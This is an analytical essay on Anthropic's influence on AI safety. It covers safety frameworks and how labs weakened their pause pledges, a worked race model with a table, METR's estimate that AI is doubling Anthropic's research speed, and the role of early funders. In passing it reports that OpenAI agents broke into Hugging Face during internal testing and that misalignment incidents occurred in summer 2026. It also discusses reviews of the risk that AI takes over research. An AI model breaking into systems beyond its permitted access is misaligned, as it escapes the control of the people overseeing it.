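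His best example is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023. It described levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to seriously help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model at each level would need. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models were about to become too capable for its safeguards.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish similar policies. Meta and xAI were among them, and both released frameworks or drafts in February 2025. All these policies use Anthropic's basic method of naming a dangerous capability, testing for it, and tying safeguards to the result.

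Anthropic was the first to publish a safety policy, but it was not the only reason other labs did so. The British government had asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and OpenAI was already working on one. Without Anthropic, most of these companies would probably have given governments something similar, perhaps later and with less detail. Some companies did not follow Anthropic's example even after promising to. Mistral and Z.ai signed up in Seoul, but the Index's reviewers found that neither had published a full framework two years later.

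The copies were also weaker than they looked. The reviewers said that companies' frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who makes decisions. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

The longest-lasting result may be California's SB 53, a law passed in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. A company cannot withdraw from a law when it becomes inconvenient. Amodei said that Anthropic played a key role in the bill and argued for a stronger version. The early policies probably helped, because it is easier to turn an existing practice into a legal duty than to invent a new one.

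### What the labs later loosened

The promise to pause would have required the greatest sacrifice from labs, and it has lasted least well. The Index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger threshold. Some of the new versions depend on what competitors do. Since April 2025, for instance, OpenAI's policy has allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

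Anthropic changed its own policy in February 2026, dropping its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Under this third version, it publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports arguing that its models are safe enough. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The Index's reviewers urged Anthropic to reverse it and said such "moving goalpost" behaviour had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

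The new approach has some advantages. METR could criticise Anthropic's risk reports in detail because the company had written down its reasoning, which a bare promise to pause would not have required. A rigid promise made in 2023 might also have forced a pause over a danger that turned out to be minor. But many people had relied on the old promise when deciding whether to work at Anthropic or support it, and the company withdrew it just as keeping it was starting to require sacrifices.

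Nathan Calvin, the campaigner Amodei was answering, also objected that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, with no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defended this too on grounds of flexibility. A company has good reason to promise less once its promises are legally enforceable. But the lack of binding rules on internal use is a serious gap, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing.

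Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had anything durable to replace it. The labs with safety-minded backers retreated from their pledges, as did Meta. Anthropic had led the others in making the promise, but its backers did not keep it from retreating too.

### How a new competitor can make a race more dangerous

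People who think Anthropic should never have existed expect a strong new lab to make every lab less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) puts this argument in mathematical form.

In their model, each lab has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety slows a lab down, so its progress is c − s, and the lab with the most progress wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A lab's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e is the enmity between labs, which ranges from 0, where a lab values a rival's safe win as much as its own, to 1, where it considers that win as bad as a disaster.

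Suppose that all the labs know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its payoff would be about s − Δ if it did this, and s × (1 − e) if it stayed behind. Overtaking pays when s is greater than Δ/e, so the safest level the leader can choose without losing the race is

s = Δ/e

or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

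The table shows what happens when a newcomer joins two existing labs and e is 0.5.

| Capabilities of the existing labs | Capability of the newcomer | Leader's margin (Δ) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | No newcomer | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

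In this example, a newcomer does the most harm when it is just behind the leader. A newcomer that gets far enough ahead makes the race safer, because its lead gives it room to take care. On average, though, extra labs raise the chance of disaster. If e is 1 and each lab's capability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster with n labs is n/(n + 1), or 67% with two labs and 75% with three.

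Armstrong and colleagues gave every lab the same enmity, which leaves out the main claim Anthropic's supporters make about the company. Suppose the newcomer with a capability of 0.8 has an enmity of only 0.1, because it would be nearly as happy for a careful rival to win. It then has no reason to overtake a leader whose safety is 0.8, since its expected payoff would be about 0.7 if it cut corners and 0.72 if it stayed behind. The chance of disaster stays at 20%, the same as if the newcomer had never joined.

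Much therefore depends on whether Anthropic would let a careful rival win. Calvin's list of complaints includes a comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei also believes that the race to the top works best from the frontier. Both statements suggest that Anthropic would be reluctant to fall behind, whatever it thinks of its rivals. A company that holds this view out of concern for safety can still put as much pressure on other labs as one that only wants to win.

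Later work is less pessimistic. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition need not reduce safety if customers, courts and regulators punish careless products. Labs that would all prefer to be careful may also need only some assurance that the others will be too. The race to the top could help here, since a safeguard that one lab has shown to be cheap costs its rivals less to adopt.

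*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) found that labs that ignore safety tend to come out ahead when the race is short, at society's expense under some conditions. In a long race, carelessness has more time to cause setbacks, and under some conditions society would even gain from more risk-taking. Christiano expects AI to take over AI research within months or years, and if he is right, the short race is the more worrying case.

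The labs' revised pledges tie their caution to what competitors do, which is some evidence that the labs behave roughly as the race models predict. But OpenAI's exception applies when a rival releases something dangerous without proper safeguards, so a careless xAI might trigger it but a careful Anthropic would not.

### How fast Anthropic is moving

By late 2026, Anthropic had become one of the leading AI labs. In November, Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

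That month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how quickly the company was improving its models. METR's staff spent 11 weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

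METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores were growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR suggested that this gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

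Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Without that help, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Most of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

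Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. This is a sensible precaution if the race is dangerous, but it prevents outsiders from checking the estimate. The redaction also suggests that Anthropic thinks it has found methods its rivals would copy.

In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was a very low risk of AI taking over research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models.

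### Restraint at the same company

Anthropic also delayed the release of its Mythos model. Amodei counts the delay among the decisions that helped safety at a real commercial cost, along with very strict filters against biological weapons, a clash with the US Department of War, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive, but he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

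A lab that delays releasing a model can still use it for its own research. In July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was unreleased and slightly stronger overall than Mythos 5. Delaying a release protects the public from misuse and gives rivals less to react to, but it may not slow the lab's own progress.

Slowing down training is a more direct form of restraint. Cotra notes that after the misalignment incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Neither had promised in advance to do so, and both had just had a scare. A lab slowing down before anything went wrong would be more impressive.

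In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law that could make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted these appeals with METR's findings.

His position may be sincere. In the race model, a leader that takes more care than its lead allows loses to a less careful lab, so a lab may want everyone to slow down while refusing to do it alone. But any lab can give this reason, including one that would find another excuse if a law were about to pass. The test is whether Anthropic supports a specific law that would slow it down. Calvin complained that a draft bill the company shared with Congress would override parts of state law and make it very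 hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

### How much of this goes back to the early funders

Tallinn and Moskovitz helped Anthropic start in 2021, when their money was probably hard to replace, so they share some responsibility for any good or harm the company has done since. But if venture capitalists would have supplied the same money, as Tallinn believes, he neither sped up the AI race nor helped spread safety policies.

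Suppose the early investors made it 5 percentage points more likely that Anthropic would become a leading lab. If Anthropic's example has lowered the risk of catastrophe by 1 point and its competition has raised it by 2, the investors lowered the risk by 0.05 points and raised it by 0.1. If its example has instead lowered the risk by 2 points and its competition has raised it by 1, they did more good than harm. Changing the 5 points to 1 or 20 changes the size of their effect but not its direction, which depends only on whether Anthropic has been good for the world, a question the Index and METR's reviews do not settle.

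The clearest links between this group of people and Anthropic's safety work are through advice and employment rather than funding. When Anthropic wrote its 2023 policy, it drew on advice from the evaluation team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center, a team that later became METR. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a forerunner of the risk reports that METR reviewed in 2026, had four main authors, including Karnofsky, who worked on it as an Anthropic employee.

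The speed-up that METR measured is even harder to link to the investors of 2021. Their $124 million had been spent long before then, and METR attributes most of the recent acceleration to AI itself. But the head start from their money may have lasted. If it brought Anthropic's work forward by three months, AI also began speeding up the company's research about three months sooner, leaving governments and other outsiders that much less time to prepare.

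No public evidence connects the early investors to the Mythos delay or the slower training, and they did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.
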